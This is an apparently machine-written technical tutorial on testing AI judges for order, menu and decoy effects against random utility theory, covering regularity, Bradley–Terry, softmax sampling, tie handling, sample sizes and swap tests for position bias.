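# Order, menu and decoy effects in AI judges, tested against random utility

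## What random utility requires of a judge's choices

An AI judge is a language model that chooses between, ranks or scores responses written by AI systems. In the simplest case, the judge reads a user's question with two answers and picks the better one. It can also score each response alone (pointwise scoring) or evaluate a longer list of responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) describes a trade-off in which judges that see two responses side by side agree more with people but also react more to length and tone.

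Developers use these choices both to evaluate AI systems and to train new ones. Judges now stand in for human labellers in both roles (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025, *Pairwise or Pointwise?*). In evaluation, a judge decides which of two systems answered better. In training, it supplies the preference labels for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Developers often use these labels to train a reward model, which is usually a language model that outputs a single score for each response instead of text (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the new system so that its responses earn higher scores. Judges' rankings are also used in best-of-N selection, where a system writes several candidate responses and keeps only the highest-ranked one (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026).

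An AI judge can give different verdicts on the same comparison. Lukassen and colleagues sent judges the same 439 comparisons twice. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the same verdict both times on 90.7% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 96.4% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 98.2%. A judge's preferences therefore appear as choice frequencies, and any account of them must specify which patterns of frequencies are possible.

### Menus, rankings and regularity

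The menu is the set of responses the judge chooses from in one question. The choice probability p(x, A) is how often the judge picks response x from menu A. For a pair, p(x over y) is short for p(x, {x, y}).

A random utility model explains a judge's choice probabilities with a probability distribution over rankings of the responses. The judge makes each choice using a ranking drawn at random from this distribution, and picks the response on the menu that ranks highest. The distribution is the same for every choice, whatever is on the menu.

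The name comes from an equivalent description, in which each response has a "utility" that fluctuates at random and the judge picks the response with the highest utility at that moment. The fluctuations may be correlated, but exact ties must have probability zero. Colonius (2020), in *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models*, credits Block and Marschak with showing in 1960 that the two descriptions are interchangeable. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies the idea to language models, arguing that if a model draws from several preference orders, its answers vary with the order drawn, and the variation need not come from mistakes in applying a single order.

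Suppose a user asks why a loaf of bread did not rise, and three systems answer. Response x is brief and correct, y is long and thorough, and z is friendly but less substantial. A judge that weighs brevity, thoroughness and tone differently from one reading to the next might draw the six possible rankings as follows.

| Ranking, best first | Weight | Pick from {x, y} | Pick from {x, z} | Pick from {y, z} | Pick from {x, y, z} |
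|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y, z | 0.30 | x | x | y | x |
| x, z, y | 0.10 | x | x | z | x |
| y, x, z | 0.25 | y | x | y | y |
| y, z, x | 0.10 | y | z | y | y |
| z, x, y | 0.15 | x | z | z | z |
| z, y, x | 0.10 | y | z | z | z |

Adding up the weights in each column gives every choice probability. On the menu {x, y}, x wins with probability 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.55 and y with 0.45. x and y each beat z with probability 0.65 when paired with it alone. On the full menu, the probabilities are 0.40 for x, 0.35 for y and 0.25 for z.

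When z is added to a menu of x and y, the probability of choosing x falls from 0.55 to 0.40, and that of choosing y falls from 0.45 to 0.35. In a random utility model, neither could have risen, because adding an option to a menu never raises the choice probability of an option already there. This property is called regularity. To prove it, let menu B contain everything in menu A and possibly more, and let x be in A.

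1. Every ranking that puts x above the rest of B also puts x above the rest of A.
2. The rankings that yield x from B are therefore a subset of those that yield x from A, so their total weight cannot be larger: p(x, B) ≤ p(x, A).

In the bread example, x's loss of 0.15 is the weight of the ranking z, x, y, the only one in which x beats y but loses to z. The proof holds for any weights. With four or more responses, however, choice probabilities can satisfy regularity and still fit no random utility model. The complete test is a longer list of inequalities, the Block–Marschak conditions.

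Random utility also permits some behaviour that looks incoherent. If the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y each have a weight of one third, then x beats y two times in three, y beats z two times in three, and z beats x two times in three. The majority verdicts form a cycle even though no single ranking contains one. The cycle can only get so strong, because a ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "x over y", "y over z" and "z over x", so p(x over y) + p(y over z) + p(z over x) cannot exceed 2. This triangle inequality matters when a judge only sees pairs, because testing regularity requires a larger menu.

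For this reason Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, do not treat consistency with random utility as proof of rationality. They give the example of a politician who tosses a coin each time to decide whether to speak as a committed republican or as a socialist, and who fits a random utility model perfectly. In choice data from 26 human subjects, they found four whose choices violated even the weakest form of stochastic transitivity but were still consistent with random utility. A judge that passes every test of random utility may likewise be a poor judge, although it does have a stable set of rankings behind its choices.

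*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses "random utility" more narrowly, taking all such models to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This condition says that if i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. It holds for models that place every response on one scale and add the same kind of independent noise to each, but not for mixtures of rankings in general, as the three-ranking cycle above shows. A judge can therefore violate strong stochastic transitivity and still be consistent with random utility in the wider sense.

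### Independence of irrelevant alternatives and the Bradley–Terry model

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a stronger rule than regularity. It requires the odds between two responses, p(x, A) divided by p(y, A), to be the same on every menu that contains both. If a new response takes any share of the choices, the shares of all the existing responses must therefore shrink in the same proportion. None of them can rise, so regularity holds whenever IIA does.

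Random utility does not imply IIA. In the bread example, the odds of x against y are 0.55/0.45 = 1.22 on the pair and 0.40/0.35 = 1.14 once z is present, which breaks IIA. Near-copies break it more severely. Suppose a judge favours the brief answer x half the time and the thorough answer y the other half, and we add y′, which is y with a few words changed. The judge still picks x when it favours brevity, and picks y or y′ at random when it favours thoroughness, so the probabilities are 0.50 for x and 0.25 each for y and y′. The odds of x against y have doubled from 1 to 2, whereas under IIA they would have stayed at 1 and x would have dropped to one third. But no response's probability has risen, and a mixture of four rankings (x, y, y′; x, y′, y; y, y′, x; y′, y, x), each with a quarter of the weight, produces this pattern.

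The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, using the example of two recordings of one piece of music. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) recounts his version and a later retelling that uses a red bus and a blue bus.

The model at which Debreu aimed is close to the one that now dominates reward modelling. The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score s and sets the log-odds of a pair equal to the difference of the scores:

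ln [p(x over y) / p(y over x)] = s(x) − s(y).

Its standard extension to larger menus, R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice model, turns each score s into a positive strength v = eˢ and gives each response a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength on the menu. Adding a third response doesn't change the ratio of the first two strengths, so IIA holds. It also increases the total, so the probability of each existing response falls and regularity holds.

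Bradley–Terry is a random utility model. Its choice probabilities can come from a random ranking in which each option takes first place with probability proportional to its strength, and second place is filled the same way from the remaining options. If x, y and z have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the six rankings have weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/4, 1/12, 1/10 and 1/15, in the order of the table above. The weights of the rankings with x above y add up to 0.6, which matches the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing x over y, 3/(3 + 2).

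Bradley–Terry is one special mixture among many, and evidence can rule it out without ruling out the others. It gives each system a single score, so the results of A against B and of B against C determine how often A should beat C. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose between two anonymous answers, depart from this prediction. Bakshi and colleagues found that the language model Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while the two models' records against other opponents implied 60.3%. Across 1.14 million decisive votes, and relative to contests between unrelated models, contests between dated versions of the same model were 1.37 times as lopsided, on the log-odds scale, as Bradley–Terry predicts.

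One explanation that fits is a random utility model with correlated noise. If utilities are scores plus normally distributed noise, with the same variance σ² for each and correlation ρ between the two, then the probability that i beats j is

Φ( (s(i) − s(j)) / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Near-copies share most of their noise, so ρ is high, the denominator is small and the better of the two wins more reliably. A single score per system cannot reproduce this, but a mixture of rankings can.

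Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested near-copies on larger menus using Jev, a typed decision model that returns a probability for each option on a list and writes no text. The options were classification labels, such as the purpose of a bank customer's message, not AI responses. On 547 contested items, the correct label initially averaged a probability of 0.656 and its strongest wrong rival 0.344. When they added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the correct label fell only to 0.640, where Luce's model predicts about 0.49. The paraphrase received 0.124, most of it from the original wrong label, which dropped to 0.236. On these averages IIA fails badly, but both original labels lost share, as regularity requires.

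### The attraction effect in human choice

Psychologists and economists had collected results like these for two decades before anyone found systematic violations of regularity. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reviews this work. In 1963 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had people choose among gambles and found that adding a gamble did not reduce the others' shares proportionally, although regularity held. Theorists responded with models in which similar options compete mainly with each other. The best known was Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972), in which a chooser discards options that lack some desired feature. These models allow violations of IIA but still imply regularity. In 1977 Luce still described regularity as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed.

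Huber, Payne and Puto produced violations of regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen. They added a decoy, an option clearly worse than one existing option but not clearly worse than the other. One of their menus offered a six-pack of beer at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 (the target) and another at $2.60 with a rating of 70 (the competitor). The decoy cost $1.80 and had a rating of 40. Nobody has reason to prefer the decoy to the target, but someone might prefer it to the competitor because it is cheaper.

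The team gave 153 business students choices of this kind in six product classes. Two weeks later, 93 of them chose again without the decoys. In that comparison, the target's share was 53% without the decoy and 56% with it. The effect was small, but the students' memory of their earlier answers may have reduced it. Huber and colleagues also compared different groups of students and found an average gain of 9.2 percentage points, with the target's share higher in 18 of 24 cases. Decoys that extended the range of the target's weaker attribute, like the low-quality beer, added 13 points. Decoys that introduced an intermediate value on its stronger attribute, such as a beer at $2.20 with a rating of 50, added only 4.

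Students picked the decoy about 2% of the time. Because the decoy took so little share, almost any shift between target and competitor would raise the share of one of them, so a violation of regularity alone would have meant little. The result was persuasive because the shift went in the direction the researchers had predicted. Pooling different people doesn't explain the result either. If each person has a fixed ranking, the population is a mixture of rankings, and the two-line proof still applies, provided the groups are comparable.

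The attraction effect differed from earlier findings because adding a decoy raised the target's share. Correlated utilities can explain the red bus and the blue bus, but no distribution over rankings can explain that rise, a limit that *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) states for random utility models as a class. The menu must change how the chooser values the options. Huber and colleagues borrow an older example of a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. Once the restaurant adds a more expensive one, the diner becomes more likely to order the dish that used to be the most expensive. An AI judge with a rule against picking the longest response would break regularity in the same way.

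Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*, list several studies that found weak or reversed attraction effects, and a careful test with films that found none. They attribute failures with visual stimuli to decoys that were worse than both the target and the competitor, instead of only the target. For example, a rectangle can match the competitor's width but have a smaller area than either option, so it loses to both. They suggest testing pairs first to check that people choose the target over the decoy nearly always, but the competitor over the decoy only about half the time. When they built star-shaped stimuli with a strong asymmetry of this kind, the attraction effect appeared. The check is even more useful for written responses, which have no price or quality rating to show whether one dominates another.

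### Order, menu and decoy effects in AI judges

An order effect, or position bias, is a change in the judge's choice that comes only from the order in which the same responses appear. The swap test measures it by presenting one pair twice, with the responses exchanged the second time. Lukassen and colleagues ran it on seven language-model judges and subtracted the changes that came from repeating the question without a swap. Swapping altered at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for the two from 2024. All eight typed decision models tested showed a clear position bias, even though every judge was instructed to ignore the order.

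A menu effect is a change in the choice between two responses caused by the other responses on offer. Bakshi and colleagues showed four judges three responses at a time to 200 user prompts. Compared with an unrelated third response of similar strength, a near-copy of one of the other two shifted the log-odds between those two by 0.10 against the copied response (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), or about 10% in the odds. Part of that shift may come from pooling prompts on which related systems do well or badly together, since the shift within single prompts was only 0.03, with an interval that includes zero. With older judges from the Llama 3 family, Tripathi and colleagues found that replacing the third response reversed the ranking of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases. Neither result directly tests regularity, which compares a menu with a larger one that contains it, because both experiments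 replaced one third response with another.

A decoy effect is the attraction effect with a judge in place of the shopper, and researchers have begun to look for it in language models. A decoy for y, the thorough answer about the loaf, could be a copy of y with one important step missing. The copy is clearly worse than y, but a judge that values detail may not find it clearly worse than the brief answer x. In the example above, the judge picks y 45% of the time when x is the only alternative. If adding the incomplete copy raises y's share to 50%, the judge has violated regularity.

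It follows from the definitions that a near-copy that splits its twin's share rules out only Bradley–Terry, while a decoy that raises its target's share rules out every random utility model. Order effects are harder to classify because a menu is a set, so p(x, A) does not include the position of x. If a judge picks x 70% of the time when x comes first and 40% when it comes second, this rules out random utility only if x in first place and x in second place count as the same option.

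## Setting up the test: options, menus and repeated answers

Regularity and the triangle inequality are rules about choice probabilities, but a tester sees only individual answers. Before questioning a judge, the tester has to decide which answers to count together, how to estimate probabilities from them and which menus to compare.

### One prompt or many

"The judge picks x 55% of the time" can mean that the judge answers one prompt many times and picks x in 55% of its answers, or that it answers many prompts once each and picks x on 55% of them. In the second, pooled reading, x must be a role, such as "the answer from system X" or "the response that the decoy resembles", rather than a single text, because each prompt has its own responses.

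Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* with two judges that each pick the same candidate half the time. One judge chooses at random on every prompt. The other gives a fixed verdict on each prompt, for the candidate on half the prompts and against it on the rest. You can tell them apart only by repeating a single prompt. The prompts in this example are rewordings of the judge's instructions, but the point also holds for different user questions.

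If the tester repeats one prompt, a violation means that the judge has no fixed mixture of rankings for that prompt, because adding an option changed how it ranked the others. This test is hard to run on people, who may remember their earlier answers. Language models have an advantage here because a fresh call carries no memory of earlier answers, as Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

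If shares pooled across prompts break regularity, the judge breaks it on at least one prompt, provided that both menus use the same prompts or random draws from the same set. This is because an average of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings, which is also why pooling different people cannot explain the attraction effect.

Passing the test on data pooled across prompts is weaker evidence than passing it on each prompt, because opposite effects can cancel out. If a decoy raises x's probability by 0.2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, x's pooled share does not change.

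Pooling prompts can even produce a false violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose x beats y 80% of the time on one prompt, and adding a third response z takes half of the choices from each, leaving 40% for x and 10% for y. On another prompt, x beats y only 20% of the time, and z attracts almost no choices. IIA holds on both prompts. In the pooled data, however, adding z lowers x from 50% to 30% and y from 50% to 45%, so the odds of x over y drop from 1 to 0.67. The pooled data still satisfy regularity, because both shares fall.

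### Softmax sampling as a random utility model

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each possible next token i it computes a number called a logit, u(i). The softmax rule turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u(j)/τ).

The temperature τ controls how random the output is. If the judge must reply with only a response's label, such as "A" or "B", its first token is its choice.

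Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove in three steps that within one prompt this rule is exactly a logit random utility model, which gives Bradley–Terry probabilities for pairs.

1. Give each token the utility u(i) + τε(i), where the ε are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e⁻ᵗ).
2. For a given value of ε(i), token i beats token j with probability exp(−e^(−ε(i)) · e^((u(j)−u(i))/τ)). Since the draws are independent, multiplying these terms over all the other tokens gives the probability that i beats every one of them.
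3. Averaging over ε(i) gives 1/K, where K is the sum of e^((u(j)−u(i))/τ) over all tokens, including i itself. This equals the softmax probability of i.

Language models don't automatically satisfy random utility, because their logits depend on the whole prompt, including the menu. When the tester adds z, the logits of the old labels can change by any amount. Suppose the labels of x and y both have a logit of 2.0 when they are the only responses. At temperature 1, and ignoring all other tokens, each wins half the time. If adding z moves the logits to 2.5 for x, 1.5 for y and −1.0 for z, x's probability rises to 0.72. The judge has then violated regularity, even though softmax holds exactly in both prompts.

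A tester can't detect a violation from a single prompt, because any set of shares on one menu fits some random utility model. Assigning each response's share to a ranking that puts it first produces such a model. Buchanan and Foster treat stability across menus as an empirical question, and in their experiments with investment portfolios a third option shifted the odds between the first two. For the same reason, a tester should not compute the probabilities for {x, y} by deleting z's label from the three-response prompt and rescaling the rest. Under softmax, that calculation satisfies IIA regardless of how the judge would have answered the real pair.

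### Token probabilities and sampled answers

A tester can estimate a choice probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, or can read it directly from the model's probabilities for the first answer token. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the probability of a "yes" verdict as the total probability of all tokens that express "yes", divided by the total for "yes" and "no" tokens together. A single sampled verdict gives only a yes or a no. Buchanan and Foster needed one query per menu for most tests of a Google model whose interface returned token probabilities. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, where they had only sampled answers, they used 20 to 50 queries per menu.

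Several tokens can express the same label, such as "A" with and without a leading space, and the tester has to add their probabilities together. Buchanan and Foster counted seven such tokens for "A" in Llama 3.1. Some interfaces reveal only part of the distribution; *Auditing the Judge* describes a commercial one that returns just the 20 most likely tokens. The tester should also check how much probability falls on tokens that name no response. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes a loose version of this check, which requires the valid verdict tokens to hold at least a thousandth of the probability. Only 6 of 21,510 judgments failed this check. Verdicts read from the token probabilities matched those from a second procedure in 97% of cases. But the probabilities can differ even when the verdicts match, so a tester who relies on token probabilities should compare them with sampled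 frequencies on a few menus.

Sampling settings can create violations of their own. A setting called top-p drops unlikely tokens, so the model samples only from the smallest set whose total probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose the judge's full probabilities are 0.82 for x and 0.18 for y, and adding z lowers them to 0.78 and 0.17, with 0.05 for z. If the threshold is 0.8, x alone exceeds it on the pair, so the judge never picks y. On the larger menu, x falls short of the threshold, so y stays in the set and the judge picks it 18% of the time. Buchanan and Foster avoid the problem by setting top-p to 1, which keeps every token. A developer who uses a judge with a lower threshold should still test it at that threshold, because the choices it makes there will grade or train other systems.

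### Temperature zero and judges that reason

At temperature zero the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so every choice probability for a single prompt is 0 or 1. A mixture of rankings can produce such choices only if all its rankings agree on the winner of every menu. If the menus include every pair, the mixture must be a single ranking. Two answers can therefore establish a violation of regularity, as when a judge picks y from {x, y} but x from {x, y, z}.

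This holds only if the judge is deterministic. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, warns that the outputs of commercial models still vary at temperature 0. Feng and colleagues found that two identical calls to the language model Qwen3.6-27B disagreed 35% of the time at temperature 1 and 0.6% of the time at temperature 0. A tester should therefore repeat the calls that produced a reversal a few times before counting it.

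A reversal at temperature zero may also come from a tiny change in the logits. Suppose y's logit is 0.01 above x's when only those two are offered, and 0.01 below it when z is added. At temperature zero, x's probability jumps from 0 to 1, which violates regularity. At temperature 1, if z takes 2% of the choices, x's probability falls from 0.498 to 0.492, and regularity holds. A result therefore applies only to the temperature used in the test.

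Verdicts also depend more on the exact wording at lower temperatures. Feng and colleagues explain this with two wordings that favour opposite verdicts equally strongly. As the temperature falls, the judge answers more consistently under each wording, but the average over the two stays at one half. For Qwen, their measure of this dependence rose almost fivefold between temperatures 1 and 0. A test that pools answers across prompts still gives useful probabilities at temperature zero, because a judge with one fixed ranking per prompt is like a population of people with one fixed ranking each.

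Judges that reason before answering require a different method. By the time such a judge writes its verdict, the reasoning has already settled it, and *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) concludes that the probabilities of the verdict token cannot show how close the decision was. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* likewise reports that asking for reasoning first collapses the spread of the verdict probabilities. The choice probability of a reasoning judge is an average over all the reasoning it might write:

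p(x, A) = Σᵣ P(r given A) · P(x given r and A),

where r is one complete piece of reasoning and A is the menu. To estimate it, the tester has to sample the whole answer, reasoning included, many times.

Judges that reason still need to be asked the same question more than once. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) describes single verdicts from reasoning judges as noisy. When Feng and colleagues let the model Gemma4-31B reason, the chance that two identical calls disagreed rose from 1.3% to 9.3% on 32 items.

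Switching reasoning off to save money changes the judge under test. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found that when the two responses were swapped, the small model Qwen3-4B gave consistent verdicts 83% of the time without reasoning and 91% with it. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiments, however, four small models showed stronger position bias when they explained before choosing.

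### Nested menus, labels and ties

A test of regularity needs nested menus, where one contains every option in the other, such as {x, y} and {x, y, z}. Options x and y must each keep exactly the same text on both menus, since even a light edit creates a new option.

The instructions should also stay the same. If the prompt mentions "two responses" for one menu and "three responses" for the other, the wording changes along with the menu. "Choose the best of the responses below" works for both. Adding z can also change the positions of the existing responses, for example by moving y from last place to the middle. Testers usually deal with this by averaging over orders, which has limits.

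Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* reports that small changes to labels or phrasing, such as "(A)" in place of "Response A", shifted choices between two responses by 5 to 10 percentage points or more, as large as many of the effects a tester hopes to find. Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference for one position by 4 to 7 points but often did not remove it. The tester can use one style of label throughout and assign them to responses at random.

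Many judges are also allowed to declare a tie. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) defends this option, arguing that forcing a choice between equally good responses adds noise. A random utility model gives ties zero probability, so the tester has to decide how to count them, and that decision can determine the result. Suppose a judge shown {x, y} picks each response 30% of the time and declares a tie the remaining 40%. When z is added, it picks x 45% of the time, y 35% and z 10%, and declares a tie the remaining 10%.

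| Treatment of ties | Share of x on {x, y} | Share of x on {x, y, z} |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outcome | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Left out | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Divided equally among the responses | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The first row looks like a large violation, and the others show none. A cautious tester can count every tie for x on the smaller menu and against x on the larger one. Here that gives 0.70 and 0.45, so the data do not establish a violation.

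Forbidding ties is simpler and may change little with a strong judge. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge that was allowed to declare ties picked one response in 97.9% of 3,662 pairs whose responses it had scored equally when rating them separately. In every pair, one response was better by the reference standard, so truly equal responses might produce more ties.

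Another approach is to model ties explicitly. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model, which extends Bradley–Terry by making the probability of a tie between responses x and y proportional to ν · exp((s(x) + s(y))/2), where s is a response's score and ν sets how common ties are. A poor fit would count against this extension, but other mixtures of rankings could still explain the choices.

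Refusals and unreadable answers raise the same problem as ties. Feng and colleagues keep them as a separate category, which made up 82% of Claude Haiku 4.5's output in one test. If their share differs between two menus, leaving them out can create or hide a rise. In a pooled test, leaving them out can also change which prompts the tester compares. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) handles this by comparing two judges only on items that both answered readably, and a tester can do the same with two menus.

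### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the tester samples n separate answers on each of two menus for one prompt. The standard error of the difference between the two shares of x, which is the typical size of its random error, is

√[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n ],

where p₁ and p₂ are the true choice probabilities. Near one half this is about √(0.5/n). A common standard is to test at the two-sided 5% level and to require 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. This requires d to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, so

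n ≈ 2.80² × 0.5 / d² ≈ 3.92 / d².

| Answers per menu | Standard error of the difference | Smallest rise detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 390 | 0.036 | 0.10 |
| 1,570 | 0.018 | 0.05 |

In the bread example, reliably detecting a decoy that raises the thorough answer's share from 45% to 50% would take about 1,570 answers per menu. Regularity rules out only increases, so a one-sided test is enough, and for a single response that takes about 1,240 answers per menu. Checking both x and y requires two tests, and halving the false-positive rate of each to compensate brings the number back to about 1,570.

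Passing the test is therefore uninformative when the sample is small. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested whether mixtures of rankings could explain how ten Llama models chose between gambles. They collected 20 answers per pair, from ten random seeds in each of two orders, and rarely found clear violations. With that many answers, the sum in the triangle inequality has a standard error of about 0.19 when all three probabilities are near one half, so the study could easily have missed moderate violations.

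Tests are most sensitive on close pairs, where the judge chooses each response about half the time. A shift of 0.2 in the log-odds moves a choice probability near one half by 0.05, but it moves a probability of 0.95 by less than 0.01, and detecting that smaller change would take about 9,000 answers per menu. A judge that reverses its verdict on a close pair is not necessarily making an error, since *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry model predicts frequent reversals there. After using a pilot to find close pairs, the tester should collect new answers for the test. Otherwise, a response that did badly in the pilot through bad luck will tend to do better later, which would look like an effect of the decoy.

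In a pooled test, the tester can use the same prompts with both menus and compare the answers prompt by prompt. Wang recommends such paired comparisons for evaluating models because they remove much of the noise from differences between questions. Suppose adding z switches the judge to x on 10% of prompts and away from x on 5%, with one answer per prompt and menu. Detecting this net rise of 0.05 with 80% power takes about 460 prompts.

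Repeated answers reduce only part of the remaining noise. With N prompts and K answers per prompt and menu, the squared standard error of the average change is

(1/N) × [V + (W₁ + W₂)/K].

V is the variance of the true change from prompt to prompt, and W₁ and W₂ are the average values of p(1 − p) on the two menus. Increasing K shrinks the second term but does not change V, so a claim about prompts in general eventually needs more prompts.

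Singling out the prompts on which the judge seems to break regularity is also risky with few repeats. If an option's true probability is one half on both menus and each menu gets 20 answers, about one prompt in five will show a rise of 0.15 or more by chance. Feng and colleagues had the same problem when they sent a judge identical prompts under different names, with two calls for each prompt and order. Their uncorrected measure of dependence on the prompt was 0.041, although the true value was zero. Their correction, which compares only separate calls with one another, brought it to −0.005.

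## Measuring order effects in pairwise verdicts

A judge that compares two responses reads one first, and its choice may depend on which one. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described this position bias in the first language-model judges, and Wang and colleagues showed that changing the order could change the ranking of systems. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) put the share of verdicts that changed with the order in such early studies at 25% to 50%. Studies of newer judges have found anything from almost no effect to near-total dependence on order.

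### The swap test

The swap test takes three steps.

1. Show the judge a prompt with response x in the first slot and y in the second, and record the verdict.
2. In a fresh call, show the same prompt with y in the first slot and x in the second.
3. Translate both verdicts from slots ("A", "B") into responses (x, y), and compare them.

If the judge sees each pair in both orders and cannot declare a tie, either the same response wins twice, the first slot wins twice, or the second slot wins twice. When one slot wins twice, the winning response changes, so the pair counts as a reversal. If the label "A" always goes with the first slot, the test cannot distinguish a preference for that slot from a preference for the letter.

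*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a human baseline in which different annotators judged the two orders of a pair, because someone who judged both may remember the pair. A reversal in this baseline can therefore come from the order or from a disagreement between two people.

### Reversal rate, first-slot rate and order term

Suppose a judge compares answers from systems X and Y on 100 prompts, once in each order.

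| Outcome | Prompts |
|---|---|
| X's answer wins twice | 40 |
| Y's answer wins twice | 30 |
| First slot wins twice | 24 |
| Second slot wins twice | 6 |

The reversal rate is the share of pairs on which the winner changes, here (24 + 6)/100 = 30%.

The first-slot rate is the share of all verdicts that go to the first slot. The 70 prompts on which the same answer wins twice contribute one first-slot verdict each, and the 24 on which the first slot wins twice contribute two each, so the rate is (70 + 2 × 24)/200 = 59%. Without an order effect it would be about 50%, however good X is, because each answer appears once in each slot.

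The order term comes from a logit model, which is Bradley–Terry with an added bonus for one slot:

ln [P(X wins) / P(Y wins)] = θ + γ when X comes first, and θ − γ when Y comes first.

Here θ is the difference between the two systems' scores and γ is the order term, which is positive if the first slot has an advantage. X wins 64 times when it comes first (40 + 24) and 46 times when it comes second (40 + 6). Its log-odds of winning are therefore ln(64/36) = 0.58 in the first slot and ln(46/54) = −0.16 in the second. Half their sum gives θ = 0.21, and half their difference gives γ = 0.37. Moving an answer from the second slot to the first adds 2γ to its log-odds, which roughly doubles its odds of winning.

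Such models long predate AI judges. *DIAL* (2026) cites a 1977 version by Davidson and Beaver. To fit such a model, the tester needs verdicts from both orders. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that a single order reveals only the sum of θ and γ, so a judge with a strong slot preference looks the same as one that finds x much better.

Using one θ for all prompts can badly understate the order term. Suppose γ is 1 on every prompt, but θ is 3 on half of them and −3 on the other half. X then wins 55% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, and fitting a single θ gives γ = 0.20. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving each pair its own θ.

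A judge can reverse many verdicts and still have a first-slot rate near ½, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in that rate. If F and S are the shares of pairs on which the first and second slot win in both orders, the reversal rate is F + S and the first-slot rate is ½ + (F − S)/2. Lukassen and colleagues found an example in Perplexity Decider, one of their typed decision models. Swapping the responses changed 8 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the question did, yet the average shift in probability towards either slot was zero.

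*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in AI responses, reports an order term and the share of verdicts that change when the two versions are swapped. Of its eight judges, only GPT-5.4 had an order term statistically indistinguishable from zero in both test conditions. Most of the others favoured the version shown second, while Llama-4-Maverick favoured the one shown first.

### How many reversals chance can produce

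Some reversals are ordinary noise. Suppose a judge prefers x and picks it with probability p in either order, with independent errors. The winner changes if the judge picks x once and y once, which happens with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p) = ½ − 2(p − ½)².

This is at most 50%, and it reaches 50% only when the judge has no preference. Averaging over pairs with different values of p cannot raise it above 50%.

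A judge that ignores the content and picks the first slot with probability q behaves differently. The winner changes whenever it picks the same slot twice, with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = ½ + 2(q − ½)²,

which is never below 50%.

Both formulas follow from a more general one. If x wins with probability a when it comes first and b when it comes second, the reversal probability is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b = ½ − 2(a − ½)(b − ½).

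It exceeds 50% only if a and b lie on opposite sides of one half. In that case, the order determines which response is more likely to win.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) took responses to 194 prompts from four open-weight model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and had a judge from each family compare every pair of families in both orders. This gave 9,312 verdicts (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges) on 4,656 swapped pairs. The winner changed in 55.4% of the swapped pairs, which is above the ceiling. The Gemma judge reversed its verdict 78.8% of the time, Yi 53.4%, Llama 47.3% and Qwen 42.1%.

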